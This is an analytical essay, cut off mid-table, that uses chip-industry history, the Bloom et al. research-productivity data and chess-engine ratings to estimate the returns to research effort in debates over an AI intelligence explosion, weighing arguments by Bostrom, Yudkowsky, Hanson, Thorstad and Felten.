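# Computing and Algorithm History as Evidence on Recalcitrance in the Intelligence Explosion Debate

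## What recalcitrance means and how the past could measure it

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, each round making the next one faster or larger. Arguments about whether one could happen depend largely on recalcitrance, the effort needed to make a system one unit more capable, and on how recalcitrance changes as the system improves. Nobody can measure the recalcitrance of an AI system that doesn't exist yet, so people on every side of the debate have looked for evidence in technologies with a long record of improvement, especially computers.

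The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In a 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

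That word is stronger than Good's premises justify. They imply a machine that is better than people at designing machines, but not how much better its successor will be. If design gets harder faster than the designers get smarter, the gains shrink every round and the process peters out. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, finds the missing premise in the philosopher David Chalmers, who called it the proportionality thesis: a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

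### Bostrom's equation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the question as a fraction in *Superintelligence* (2014):

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system. Early on, human researchers supply nearly all of it. Past a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system itself supplies most of it, so optimization power grows along with the system's intelligence. Whether an explosion follows then depends on recalcitrance.

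*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) considers two cases, both of which assume that the effort a system puts into improving itself rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows linearly, without an explosion.

Benthall also complained that Bostrom gave no units for any of the three quantities. The choice of units greatly affects how we read the historical record. Suppose a program's speed doubles every year while the same team works on it. If progress is measured in speed, each year's work adds twice as much as the last, so recalcitrance halves every year, but if progress is counted in doublings, each year's work produces one and recalcitrance stays constant. Both descriptions are correct, and two people using different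 units can argue for a long time without noticing that they agree on the facts.

### Yudkowsky's k

Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), instead starts from an analogy with a nuclear pile, where $k$ is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces by splitting atoms. The chain reaction dies out if $k$ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. For AI, $k$ is the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement produces.

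The pile also shows why the length of each round matters. Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago, the first to sustain a reaction, ran at $k = 1.0006$ in December 1942, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. The doubling was that slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons are released late, by the decay of short-lived fission products, and without them $k$ would have been below 1. If the prompt neutrons alone had brought $k$ to 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing by analogy, since uranium isn't intelligent, and uses the pile only as a simple process to consider before a complicated one.

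He then sketches three scenarios. In the *fizzle*, $k$ is below 1. Most search spaces are exponentially large and the easiest improvements are found first, so an AI that does $w$ units of work gains only about $\log(w)$ units of improvement. Reinvesting the gains hardly helps, because with base-10 logarithms a million units of work return 6 units of improvement, and adding those 6 to the original million raises the return to only about 6.000003.

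In the *combustion* scenario, $k$ is slightly above 1. The world economy already consists of many intelligent agents who reinvest their gains, and it has grown roughly exponentially for many decades. AIs join this economy a few at a time, each contributes only a small part of the progress in computer science, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky roughly attributes this view to the economist Robin Hanson, though he says Hanson hadn't confirmed the description.

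In the *explosion*, $k$ is well above 1 and the rounds are short, because an AI rewrites its own software or gets more machines without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. The argument for this scenario comes from evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not require exponentially more selection. Humans have also never been able to use the gains from farming or science to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, which an AI could do. Yudkowsky calls his own short version of the evolutionary point "incredibly oversimplified", which seems fair, since three species make a very rough scale of intelligence.

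### The growth-economics version

Nobody has a data series for $k$. Economists do have data for a related quantity, and it comes from a law of motion for ideas that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

- $A$ is the efficiency of the technology. For AI, think of the hours of human-equivalent research you get from a fixed amount of computation. The left-hand side is its percentage growth rate.
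- $E$ is the research effort going in at a given moment, and $\theta$ is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- $\lambda$ describes what happens when more people work at once. At $\lambda = 1$, twice the researchers make twice the progress. Below 1 they get in each other's way or duplicate work.
- $\beta$ describes how the difficulty changes as the technology improves. When $\beta$ is positive, each further percent of improvement takes more effort than the last.

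The ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ measures the returns to research effort. It is the number of times efficiency doubles, over the long run, each time cumulative research inputs double.

Now let AI do the research. If $c$ is the stock of computing hardware and it stays constant, the effort is $E = cA$, and substituting gives:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

Everything hangs on the exponent $\lambda - \beta$. Take $\beta$ to be positive. If $r$ exceeds 1, then $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$, the growth rate rises as $A$ rises, and each doubling comes sooner than the one before. At $r = 1$ the growth is exponential. Below 1 the technology keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer. (So $r > 1$ is a higher bar than $k > 1$. A pile with a fixed $k$ above 1 and rounds of fixed length only grows exponentially, which corresponds to $r = 1$.)

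Bostrom's recalcitrance drops out of this with one more step. Set $\lambda = 1$ and multiply the original equation through by $A$:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{1-\beta} E = \frac{E}{A^{\beta-1}/\theta}$$

This is Bostrom's fraction if $A$ is intelligence and $E$ is optimization power. Recalcitrance is then proportional to $A^{\beta-1}$. Constant recalcitrance means $\beta = 1$, so $r = 1$, and falling recalcitrance means $r$ is above 1. In Benthall's straight-line case, $\beta = 2$, so $r = 1/2$.

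Research productivity, the percentage improvement you get per unit of research effort, is $\theta A^{-\beta}$ when $\lambda = 1$, and it falls as efficiency rises whenever $\beta$ is above zero. It can therefore fall for decades in a technology whose $r$ is above 1. Say $\beta = 1/2$, so $r = 2$, and let efficiency rise fourfold. Research productivity halves, so a lab staffed by humans would need twice as many researchers to keep up its percentage rate of progress. But an automated lab now gets four times the research labor out of the same machines, so its growth rate doubles despite the lower productivity. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore doesn't by itself refute an intelligence explosion, because the outcome depends on how fast they are getting harder.

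Past growth rates can be used to estimate $r$. Suppose a technology improved at a steady percentage rate while the research effort behind it also grew at a steady rate. Then $A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$ must have stayed constant, which requires $r$ to equal the growth rate of $A$ divided by the growth rate of $E$. For example, if a technology's efficiency doubled every year while its research workforce doubled every two years, $r$ was 2. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) bases its case on this comparison and concludes that AI software probably improved faster than the number of researchers grew.

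The model leaves things out, and the omissions point in different directions. Epoch AI warns that research needs experiments as well as thinking. If better software doesn't make those experiments much cheaper, a fixed stock of hardware holds progress back and the equation overstates the case for an explosion. On the other hand, $A$ measures how cheaply AI can do research and leaves out how clever the AI is. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something like a lower bound, since the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. (That paper uses $r$ for $1+\lambda-\beta$, a different quantity with the same threshold of 1.)

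The same paper shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without becoming infinite in finite time. The solution to $dA/dt = A\log A$, for instance, is an exponential of an exponential, which is finite at every future time. A vertical asymptote requires the time per round of improvement to shrink towards zero. As with Fermi's delayed neutrons, a slow step in the loop limits how quickly rounds can follow one another, however large the return on each round.

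### Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance

Chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* surveys ways of making a mind or an institution smarter, most of which seem hard to push further. According to *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a summary by Katja Grace of MIRI for an online reading group on the book, better diet and public health run into steeply diminishing returns, and a vast amount of work on organizations makes the world only a couple of percent more productive per year. Bostrom thought AI might be easier to improve. If only one key insight were missing, a single discovery could produce a leap. If spare hardware were available, a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying machines. A system that reads at machine speed could also become much more capable by reading the whole internet. Meanwhile, interest and investment would increase optimization power. Bostrom concluded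 that the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence would more likely take between minutes and years than decades, though he didn't rule out decades.

Grace found this argument weak. Spare hardware and spare content each give a one-time gain, which may be used up before it matters. A system that reads at enormous speed would probably have read most of the internet before it reached human level, and a project that found hardware cheap and useful would probably already be using plenty of it. These gains look large only if you assume that AI arrives at human level with all the easy improvements still to be made. Missing insights with large effects also seem rare, and you could say of any unfinished project that it is waiting for one.

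One member of the reading group suggested that a subhuman system may not be able to read at all, so that the library becomes useful all at once. But as the same commenter saw, you then have to explain why the ability to read would arrive so suddenly, and the overhang doesn't explain that.

Events have favored Grace on content. Developers train language models to predict internet text, so the models took in that text while they were still quite stupid. The same is partly true of hardware. Forethought describes GPT-3 as basically a scaled-up GPT-2, which is what you'd expect if developers use more hardware as it becomes available. The missing insight is harder to rule out. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports that its researchers had seen no convincing argument that a large jump in AI progress is more likely than the very low base rate for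 all technologies, but they call the question open.

Grace also had doubts about the numerator. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05% of its work time, so its next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop would be very slow. Bostrom's crossover requires a project that produces most of its own inputs, and Grace thought the chapter gave too little sense of how far away that was.

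### Which history, and how to read it

Recalcitrance on the AI path is an empirical matter, but the historical cases Yudkowsky lists differ widely. Exponentially more computing power gives a fixed chess program roughly linear gains in playing strength. Exponentially growing investment in chips has produced exponentially better chips. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, yet it is doubtful that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. After the printing press, the number of books written in Europe grew faster than exponentially.

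Yudkowsky concludes that no single law of returns covers the list. All of these curves hold at once, and since most were fairly regular, each must reflect something about how its own process works. The task is to find a causal model that fits all of them, rather than treat the curve that looks most like one's view of AI as the relevant precedent.

Hanson takes what psychologists call the outside view, which means forecasting a case from the record of similar cases and ignoring the details that make it seem special. For example, people tend to guess too early when asked when they will finish their Christmas shopping, and the date they finished last year is a better forecast. Hanson's record for AI is the great accelerations in growth, which he lists as animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From their spacing and size, he estimated in 2008 that another transition might be due within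 a century or so, and that the economy would then double every week to month. The outside view can therefore produce startling forecasts, but Hanson rejects the idea of a small project that improves itself past everyone else. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which collects the two men's blog posts from 2008, he observes that tools have always helped to improve each other. He adds that these bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

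His best reason is that we have no data from the remote future to correct our mistakes about it. Anyone can invent an abstraction such as "optimization power" and build a story on it. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things", he writes, so we should use concepts that have already proved themselves on things we know well.

Yudkowsky's answer borrows from the economist Robert Lucas. In the 1970s economists had a well-measured curve relating unemployment to inflation, based on years when the Federal Reserve was holding inflation down. When the Fed stopped doing so to push unemployment lower, employers and workers changed their expectations, and the curve shifted. Lucas argued that a measured trend can break when you change the conditions that produced it, so you need a model of the underlying causes.

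Moore's law, the observed doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, is a trend that human engineers produced. Yudkowsky asks whether the next generation of chips would still take the usual two years if minds running a million times faster took over the work. They would get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds, so surely it wouldn't, even if they had to wait for factories and experiments. This is his best reason, and he seems right that the old trend wouldn't survive. But the argument doesn't establish what the new trend would be, and Yudkowsky concedes that his model makes only vague, qualitative predictions.

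People who use the outside view keep choosing different records, and the method gives them no way to decide which is best. The futurist Ray Kurzweil extrapolates Moore's law, and Hanson extrapolates from farming and industry. One online commenter put the whole subject in the class of beliefs that a new world is coming, and gave that class a success rate of 0%. Causal models have the same problem, but you can check their parts against separate pieces of evidence.

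The growth equation is a sort of compromise. We estimate it from measured trends, as Hanson would want, and its separate term for research effort lets us ask what happens when AI supplies that effort. But the values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are still estimated from human research. If AI systems duplicate more work than people do, or find ideas that people would have missed, both values could change, and Lucas's objection would then apply to $r$ as much as to Moore's law.

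## Moore's law and the growing cost of better chips

Ray Kurzweil once had a graph of Moore's law on which a single smooth trend ran through three events: a $1,000 computer as powerful as a human brain, one a thousand times as powerful, and one a billion times as powerful. When Yudkowsky first found himself in the same room as Kurzweil, in 2001, he asked whether it made sense to extend a trend that human engineers had produced into a world with minds that had a billion times their computing power. Kurzweil replied that superintelligence was exactly what would keep Moore's law going. He also seemed to suggest that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as the superintelligence got better at improving them. (He was answering on the spot, and Yudkowsky notes that he may have changed his mind since.)

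Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match. In his view, which applies the Lucas critique to chips, each generation has some underlying difficulty, and Moore's law reflects how fast human engineers got through it. But the graph alone doesn't show how the difficulty changed. Yudkowsky points out that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to meet the schedule the industry expected, in which case the line could be straight even if the difficulty changed very unevenly. Learning about recalcitrance from chips therefore also requires knowing how much effort went into them.

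### Researchers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky had already put his side of the argument into an equation in a 2008 blog post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*. Suppose that chip designers are uploads, meaning software copies of human minds, and that they run on the chips they make. Their rate of progress would then depend on whether Moore's law follows the calendar or the time researchers spend thinking. We can't tell which from history, because human brains have always run at the same speed, but it would be odd if Moore's law followed the calendar.

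So let chip speed double for every 18 months that the researchers experience. The first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers now run twice as fast, so the second takes 9 months by the calendar, and the third takes 4.5. The series adds up to 36 months, by which time there have been infinitely many doublings. In continuous form, with $y$ for the time the researchers have experienced and $e^y$ for the speed of their chips:

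$$\frac{dy}{dt} = e^y, \qquad y = -\ln(C - t)$$

The speed is $1/(C-t)$, which goes to infinity at the finite time $C$. (With the same 18-month doubling, the continuous version gets there after $18/\ln 2$, or about 26 months, because the researchers speed up during each generation instead of waiting for the end of it.)

The idea predates the post. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord traces it to a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI. In Solomonoff's version, the first doubling takes two years and the doublings reach infinity after four.

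Yudkowsky said that none of this would happen, because you can't do infinite computation in finite time unless physics is very different from what we think. The model also has the whole economy running on the chips, including the customers who buy them and the investors who pay for the factories, and it gives everyone robotic hands and sensors that speed up as much as their minds do. It makes the researchers faster but no smarter, which he thought left out the interesting part of an intelligence explosion.

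The model is still useful for thinking about obstacles. Suppose an obstacle would have stalled chip progress in our world for ten years before somebody found a way around it. The uploads would also need ten years of their own time, but if their chips were already 64 times as fast as ours, about eight weeks would pass in our world.

### Engineers who only use computers

Chip designers use computers, so better chips can help them design the next ones, but Yudkowsky guessed that this feedback was weak. If Intel's engineers in 2008 had only machines from 1998, with everything else unchanged, each doubling might take 19 months by his estimate. If they had machines from 2018, sealed so that nobody could copy the technology, it might take 17. Uploaded researchers, whose minds run on the chips, would work 64 times as fast on chips from six doublings ahead.

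Yudkowsky admitted he didn't work at Intel and invited correction. A commenter called GenericThinker replied that engineers have to simulate a modern chip before they build it, and that 1998 hardware couldn't do the job. Yudkowsky thought Intel would just buy a lot of old machines and connect them. Jed, who had spent two years in process engineering at Intel, explained why this wouldn't work well. The slowest signal paths limit a chip's speed, finding them takes realistic physical simulation, and software that spreads such simulations over many processors is hard to write and harder to change. Jed thought progress was probably close to linear in computing power. Yudkowsky thanked him and said he'd had no idea Intel relied so heavily on physics simulations.

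When Yudkowsky asked for numbers, though, Jed's answer was more mixed. He said that with computers from ten years ahead, a design cycle might run hundreds of times faster. But the number of transistors on a chip depends on the manufacturing process, and developing a new process takes a lot of physical experimentation, much of which faster computers wouldn't speed up at all. Jed expected Intel to use the extra computing power to try stranger designs. So Yudkowsky was wrong about how much chip design depends on computers, but he may have been roughly right about transistor counts, which Moore's law describes.

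Hanson objected to the word "recursive", which could mean only that several things help each other grow. Many processes do that without accelerating. If the word means accelerating growth, he argued, nobody yet knows whether faster researchers working on faster chips would be recursive. He added that the model left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include. Yudkowsky replied that by "adding a recursion" he meant taking a curve $y = F(t)$ and replacing it with $dy/dt = F(y)$, and he agreed that the result needn't shoot upward. With a weak enough $F$, the new curve grows more slowly than the old one.

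### Bostrom's eighteen months

In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom makes a similar calculation. He supposes that human effort doubles an AI system's capacity every 18 months, which he describes as roughly in line with Moore's law combined with better software. If this happens "by means of roughly constant optimization power", he says, recalcitrance must be falling as the inverse of the system's power. The inference is correct if you measure progress by capacity itself rather than by the number of doublings, as with the earlier example of a program that the same team makes twice as fast every year.

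Now let the system contribute to its own improvement. Write $I$ for its intelligence, which in this model is also the effort it supplies, and $c$ for the constant effort from outside. With recalcitrance proportional to $1/I$, and a constant $k$ to set the pace:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = k\,(c + I)\,I$$

When $I$ is tiny, this is just the 18-month doubling, which fixes $kc$ at $\ln 2/18$ per month. Start the clock when the AI supplies half the effort, so that $I = c$. The solution is:

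$$\frac{I}{c + I} = \frac{1}{2} \cdot 2^{t/18}$$

The left-hand side approaches 1 as $I$ goes to infinity, and the right-hand side reaches 1 at $t = 18$ months. Setting $I = 2c$ in the same formula gives 7.5 months for the first doubling. A thousandfold increase takes just under 18 months. David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) reports these figures from the book.

Everything here depends on the constant effort. In terms of the growth equation, recalcitrance proportional to $1/I$ means $\beta = 0$, so that each doubling costs exactly as much research as the one before, however far the technology has come. Yudkowsky makes a similar assumption in his 2013 paper. He argues there that any steadily rising difficulty curve that prevents an explosion would wrongly imply that human engineers should have managed only subexponential progress. This holds if the number of engineers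 stays constant. If their number grows exponentially, they can get exponential progress out of a technology with $r$ well below 1. (Elsewhere in the same paper he notes that Intel's investment did grow exponentially, and that computing power doubled faster than the investment did.)

### Eighteen times the effort

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures the research effort behind Moore's law. It divides the combined research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. The version published in 2020 gives the same factor.

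Many models of economic growth share Bostrom's premise that constant effort produces constant percentage growth, and Bloom and colleagues set out to test it. If it were true of chips, 18 times the effort would have made progress 18 times as fast, and transistor counts in 2014 would have been doubling about every six weeks. Instead, research productivity fell by an average of 6.8% per year.

Thorstad concludes that Bostrom misread the history. He argues that good ideas run out the way easily caught fish in a pond do, and that using AI to search for them won't change this because the limit is in the supply of ideas. He says that once the 18-fold rise is included in Bostrom's model, recalcitrance increases and growth is not even exponential.

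The first half of this is right, since effort wasn't constant and Bostrom's premise requires it to be. But the second half switches from Bostrom's measure, effort per unit of capability, to effort per doubling. A doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as a doubling in 1971. The effort per added transistor therefore fell by a factor of about 165,000, which is a large fall, though less than the factor of three million that Bostrom's premise requires.

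Thorstad's second objection is that intelligence doesn't grow in proportion to the number of transistors. The best chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but it would be strange to say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. So if $I$ has to mean intelligence, Bostrom can't take its growth rate from Moore's law. This is a good objection to Bostrom's calculation, but it doesn't affect the version in which researchers run on their own chips. Once an AI can do the research, doubling the computing power lets you run twice as many copies of it, or perhaps one copy twice as fast, even if no copy becomes more intelligent.

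### From eighteenfold to r

From 1971 to 2014, transistor count doubled about 21 times, while effort rose 18-fold, or about 4 doublings. Dividing the doublings of output by the doublings of effort gives an $r$ of about 5.

Bloom and colleagues get the same answer from growth rates. Transistor counts grew 35% per year while research productivity fell about 7% per year, so $\beta$ is $7/35$, or 0.2. With their assumption that $\lambda = 1$, $r$ is 5. Other ways of counting the firms' research give increases in effort from 8-fold to 26-fold, which put $r$ from about 7 down to about 4.6. Even if you count only Intel, whose research grew 347-fold as it grew from a very small company into a giant, $r$ is about 2.5.

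So research productivity fell 18-fold in a technology whose returns were five times what an explosion needs. The fall makes little difference to the earlier calculations. With $\beta = 0.2$, each doubling takes about 15% more research than the last, but the researchers are twice as fast. Yudkowsky's series becomes 18 months, 10.3 months, 5.9 months and so on, and speed reaches infinity after 42 months instead of 36. Bostrom's 18 months become about 23, if human effort alone would still produce an 18-month doubling at the start of that period.

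Thorstad warns that even slowly diminishing returns can compound into a large loss of productivity over many rounds of improvement. But research labor compounds too. After a thousandfold improvement, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 4, while the amount of labor has grown by a factor of 1,000.

Chips are an unusual case, however. Of all the cases for which Bloom and colleagues estimate a positive $\beta$, chips have the lowest by a wide margin:

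| Technology | Period | $\beta$ | $r = 1/\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Sales of listed US firms | three decades | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Productivity of the US economy | 1930–2015 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Wheat yields (two measures) | 1969–2009 | 3.7–6.8 | 0.15–0.3 |
| Corn yields (two measures) | 1969–2009 | 4.5–7.2 | 0.15–0.2 |

If chips had the $\beta$ of the whole economy, the uploads' second doubling would take about eight years instead of 9 months, and the third would take about 42 years. People who argue from Moore's law are using the most favorable case on the list. It may be the right case for AI hardware, but AI software is a different technology with its own estimates of $r$.

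### What the effort measure includes

An $r$ of 5 describes what happens when all the inputs to research grow together. Bloom and colleagues measure research input by spending, which they express as a number of researchers, but firms spent part of that money on equipment and materials. AI would supply the thinking, but not automatically more clean rooms, test wafers or electron microscopes.

How much this matters depends on how large a part thinking plays in progress. Suppose doubling the thinking alone, with the same laboratories, multiplies the rate of progress by $2^s$. When AI running on the improved chips does the thinking, the growth rate scales as $A^{s - 0.2}$, so progress accelerates only if $s$ is above 0.2. That threshold seems low, but Jed's distinction suggests that $s$ may be high for designing chips and much lower for developing the manufacturing process, on which transistor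 counts depend.

The value of $s$ may also change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that thinking and physical capital complement each other in research, so adding AI labor to the same equipment becomes less useful as the labor grows. A value of $s$ that starts above 0.2 could then fall below it. The industry added its researchers gradually over four decades, and Bloom and colleagues suspect that duplicated work is a bigger problem when effort rises suddenly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* conservatively estimates that 100 times the research effort within one year would be equivalent to speeding research up only 30-fold.

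Thorstad points out that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that tightly packed circuits overheat, and that a new plant costs billions of dollars. Most forecasters he cites expect Moore's law to end within the decade or think it already has. *Below the Surface* (2026) observes that physical limits and rising costs both affect Moore's law and are hard to tell apart. This makes it hard to extrapolate, because more research can offset rising costs, which $\beta$ measures, but an absolute physical limit would stop the process whatever $\beta$ had been before. The value of 0.2 comes from a period that ended in 2014 and can't be used to locate such a limit.

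### Factories and the length of a round

Even with high returns and plenty of room for improvement, new chips have to be built before anything can run on them. Ord calls the time each trip around the loop takes the generation time, and shows that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation times have a finite sum. Yudkowsky's generation times of 18, 9, 4.5 months and so on meet this condition. Generation times of one year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so infinitely many generations can't be completed by any date.

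The size of each improvement matters surprisingly little to this result. If the length of round $n$ shrinks like $1/n$, a system can multiply its capability by $2^A$ each round, where $A$ is its current capability, and still be finite at every date. If the length shrinks like $1/n^{1.01}$, capability becomes infinite in finite time even if the gains shrink like $1/n$.

Factories make it hard to meet the condition. Suppose building and equipping a plant takes at least six months, which is probably generous, however clever the designers are. Yudkowsky's rounds then last 18 months, 9 months, and then 6 months each. After 36 months, the chips are 8 times as fast as at the start, whereas in the original model they are infinitely fast by then. Some steps in chipmaking take far longer. Ord gives the example of designing a successor to EUV lithography, the process that uses extreme ultraviolet light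 to print the finest features on chips, as a loop that lasts decades.

Growth can still be fast when each round has a minimum length. Researchers who think 8 times as fast can keep working during construction, and they might design the next plant to skip a generation or two. Even with rounds of fixed length, growth can outpace any exponential if each round brings a large enough improvement. Ord finds it quite plausible that each round would instead bring about the same percentage improvement, in which case growth would eventually become exponential, though much faster than human researchers could manage.

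Yudkowsky doesn't expect an intelligence explosion to wait for better chips. He called Moore's law a "red herring" in 2008, and in his 2013 paper he argued that an AI would look for other improvements first. An investment that returns 0.1% every hour, with the gains reinvested, grows more than 6,000-fold in a year, which beats one that pays back 100-fold after a year. New chip factories are like the yearly investment, while better code is more like the hourly one for as long as the AI can keep finding improvements.

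## Chess engines and other algorithms

Improving an algorithm doesn't require a new factory, so the history of algorithms resembles what an AI would face in improving its own software more closely than the history of chips does. Chess has one of the longest records, with program ratings going back to the 1960s on the same Elo scale used for human players.

Elo ratings are relative. If a player is rated $d$ points above an opponent, the share of the points that the player should expect to win, counting a draw as half a point, is:

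$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points gives 64%, 200 gives 76% and 400 gives 91%, whether the players are beginners or world champions.

### Felten's straight line

In January 2018 the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to argue against an intelligence explosion, on the blog of CITP, the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. The ratings of the best programs had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years. Over the same period computing capacity grew exponentially, and so, he said, did the performance of the algorithms. If designing better machines works like this, so that exponentially more intelligence brings only linearly better designs, then intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm:

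$$\frac{dI}{dt} \propto \log I$$

By time $T$ it has then grown roughly like $T \log T$, only slightly faster than linear growth. Felten said we can't know whether machine design has returns like these, but he found it very plausible, having studied computational complexity.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) finds that linear performance gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration took exponential increases in computing power. It attributes between 49% and 94% of the improvement in these fields to computing power.

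In chess, though, the straight line comes partly from the Elo scale. A lead of 400 Elo points means winning ten game points for every one lost, and a lead of 800 means a hundred for every one, so Elo is a logarithm of the odds. If we instead measure strength by $s = 10^{\text{Elo}/400}$, player A's expected share of the game points against player B is $s_A/(s_A + s_B)$, and the predictions are the same as before. But chess programs have gained about 50 Elo points per year over the long run, which on this scale multiplies their strength by 4/3 every year. Their strength doubles every 2.4 years, almost as fast as the number of transistors on a chip.

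In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten accepted the mathematics and called the alternative scale "ExpElo". He still thought Elo was the more natural measure, because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone was arguing about AI, and the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide. These are good reasons to use Elo for sorting chess players, but they have little to do with how much research a machine can do. One reader objected that game results only put players in order, so any numerical scale is arbitrary, and Felten conceded that this was arguably correct for chess.

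Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, offers a better way to choose a measure. To predict whether self-improvement will accelerate, she suggests measuring progress in the same units as the inputs. For an AI on fixed hardware, the input is the amount of research the hardware can support, and the chess equivalent is the computation a program needs to play at a given level. Felten himself said algorithms had improved exponentially, so on this measure his example shows steady percentage growth.

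Felten's logarithm might still describe how much smarter each new machine is, but a lab can also run more machines. A reader named Michael Morehouse asked Felten why it wouldn't count as an explosion if machines stopped getting smarter but grew in number. Felten replied that we could already make as many near-perfect chess players as we liked, and that they would hardly change human life. He was right about chess players, but a very large number of competent AI researchers would be more useful.

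Felten also argued that ratings would soon hit a ceiling. If games last 50 moves, a program that errs on 1% of its moves makes about one mistake every two games, so it plays roughly half its games perfectly. Even if it only draws those and loses all the others, it scores 25% against a perfect player, which puts it within 200 points of the highest possible rating. The chess researcher Ken Regan had estimated that maximum at about 3600, and the best programs of 2018 were already at 3400 to 3500. But a ceiling on ratings wouldn't stop programmers from reaching the same rating with less computation, and research has no obvious equivalent of the perfect game.

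### Deep Blue against Deep Rybka

Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from chess, that the algorithms had recently improved much faster than the hardware. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was rated about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion floating-point operations per second. Deep Rybka 3, a program from 2008, was rated 3,202 on a desktop chip that, by his figures, ran at 2.4 billion. That would be about 500 more points with a fifth of the computing power.

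Both computing figures look wrong. Deep Blue relied on purpose-built chess hardware, as Coding Horror's *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers* describes, and the figure of 11.8 billion operations per second can't include it. Elsewhere in his paper, Yudkowsky says Deep Blue examined two billion moves per second, which would leave about six operations per move. The usual figure is 200 million positions per second, but the resulting 60 operations per position would also be too few. Rybka's figure of 2.4 billion is the clock speed of its chip. The chip had four cores, each capable of more than one operation per tick, so it could do more than 9.6 billion operations per second. The Deep Blue error makes the gain from software look too small, and the Rybka error makes it look too large.

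The ratings aren't really comparable either. Rybka's is based on 1,251 games on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, while Deep Blue played very few games. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, Deep Blue won its six-game 1997 rematch against Kasparov 3½–2½. If it had lost one of the games it won, the Elo formula would put it 117 points lower relative to Kasparov. The Swedish list also moved to faster computers when Deep Rybka 3 took the lead, and the average program on it gained 120 points.

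Grace has a cleaner comparison from another rating list, which ran every program on equivalent hardware. The best engine of 2013 was 256 points stronger than the best engine of 2006. Posters on chess forums estimate that doubling processor speed adds about 60 points. At that rate, the software gain would equal about four doublings in seven years, roughly the pace of Moore's law. But if a doubling added only 30 points, as some of her other data suggest, the gain would equal eight or nine doublings, and Yudkowsky would be right.

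He also observed that chess programmers put in far less effort than Intel. This suggests that progress in chess software took little work, but $r$, the returns to research effort, depends on how fast that effort grew, and even a small effort can grow quickly.

### Six domains

Grace looked at six fields to see how algorithms usually improve:

| Field | What Grace found |
|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (SAT): finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula | Programs in competitions improved by 5–15% per year |
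| Game playing | Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points per year and Go programs about one handicap stone, with roughly half of each gain due to hardware |
| Factoring | The largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits per year, with the contribution of hardware unclear |
| Physics simulation | Roughly half of the gains came from hardware |
| Operations research | Some programs for optimization with whole-number quantities doubled in speed every year on modern hardware |
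| Machine learning | Percentage accuracy improved, with steeply diminishing gains |

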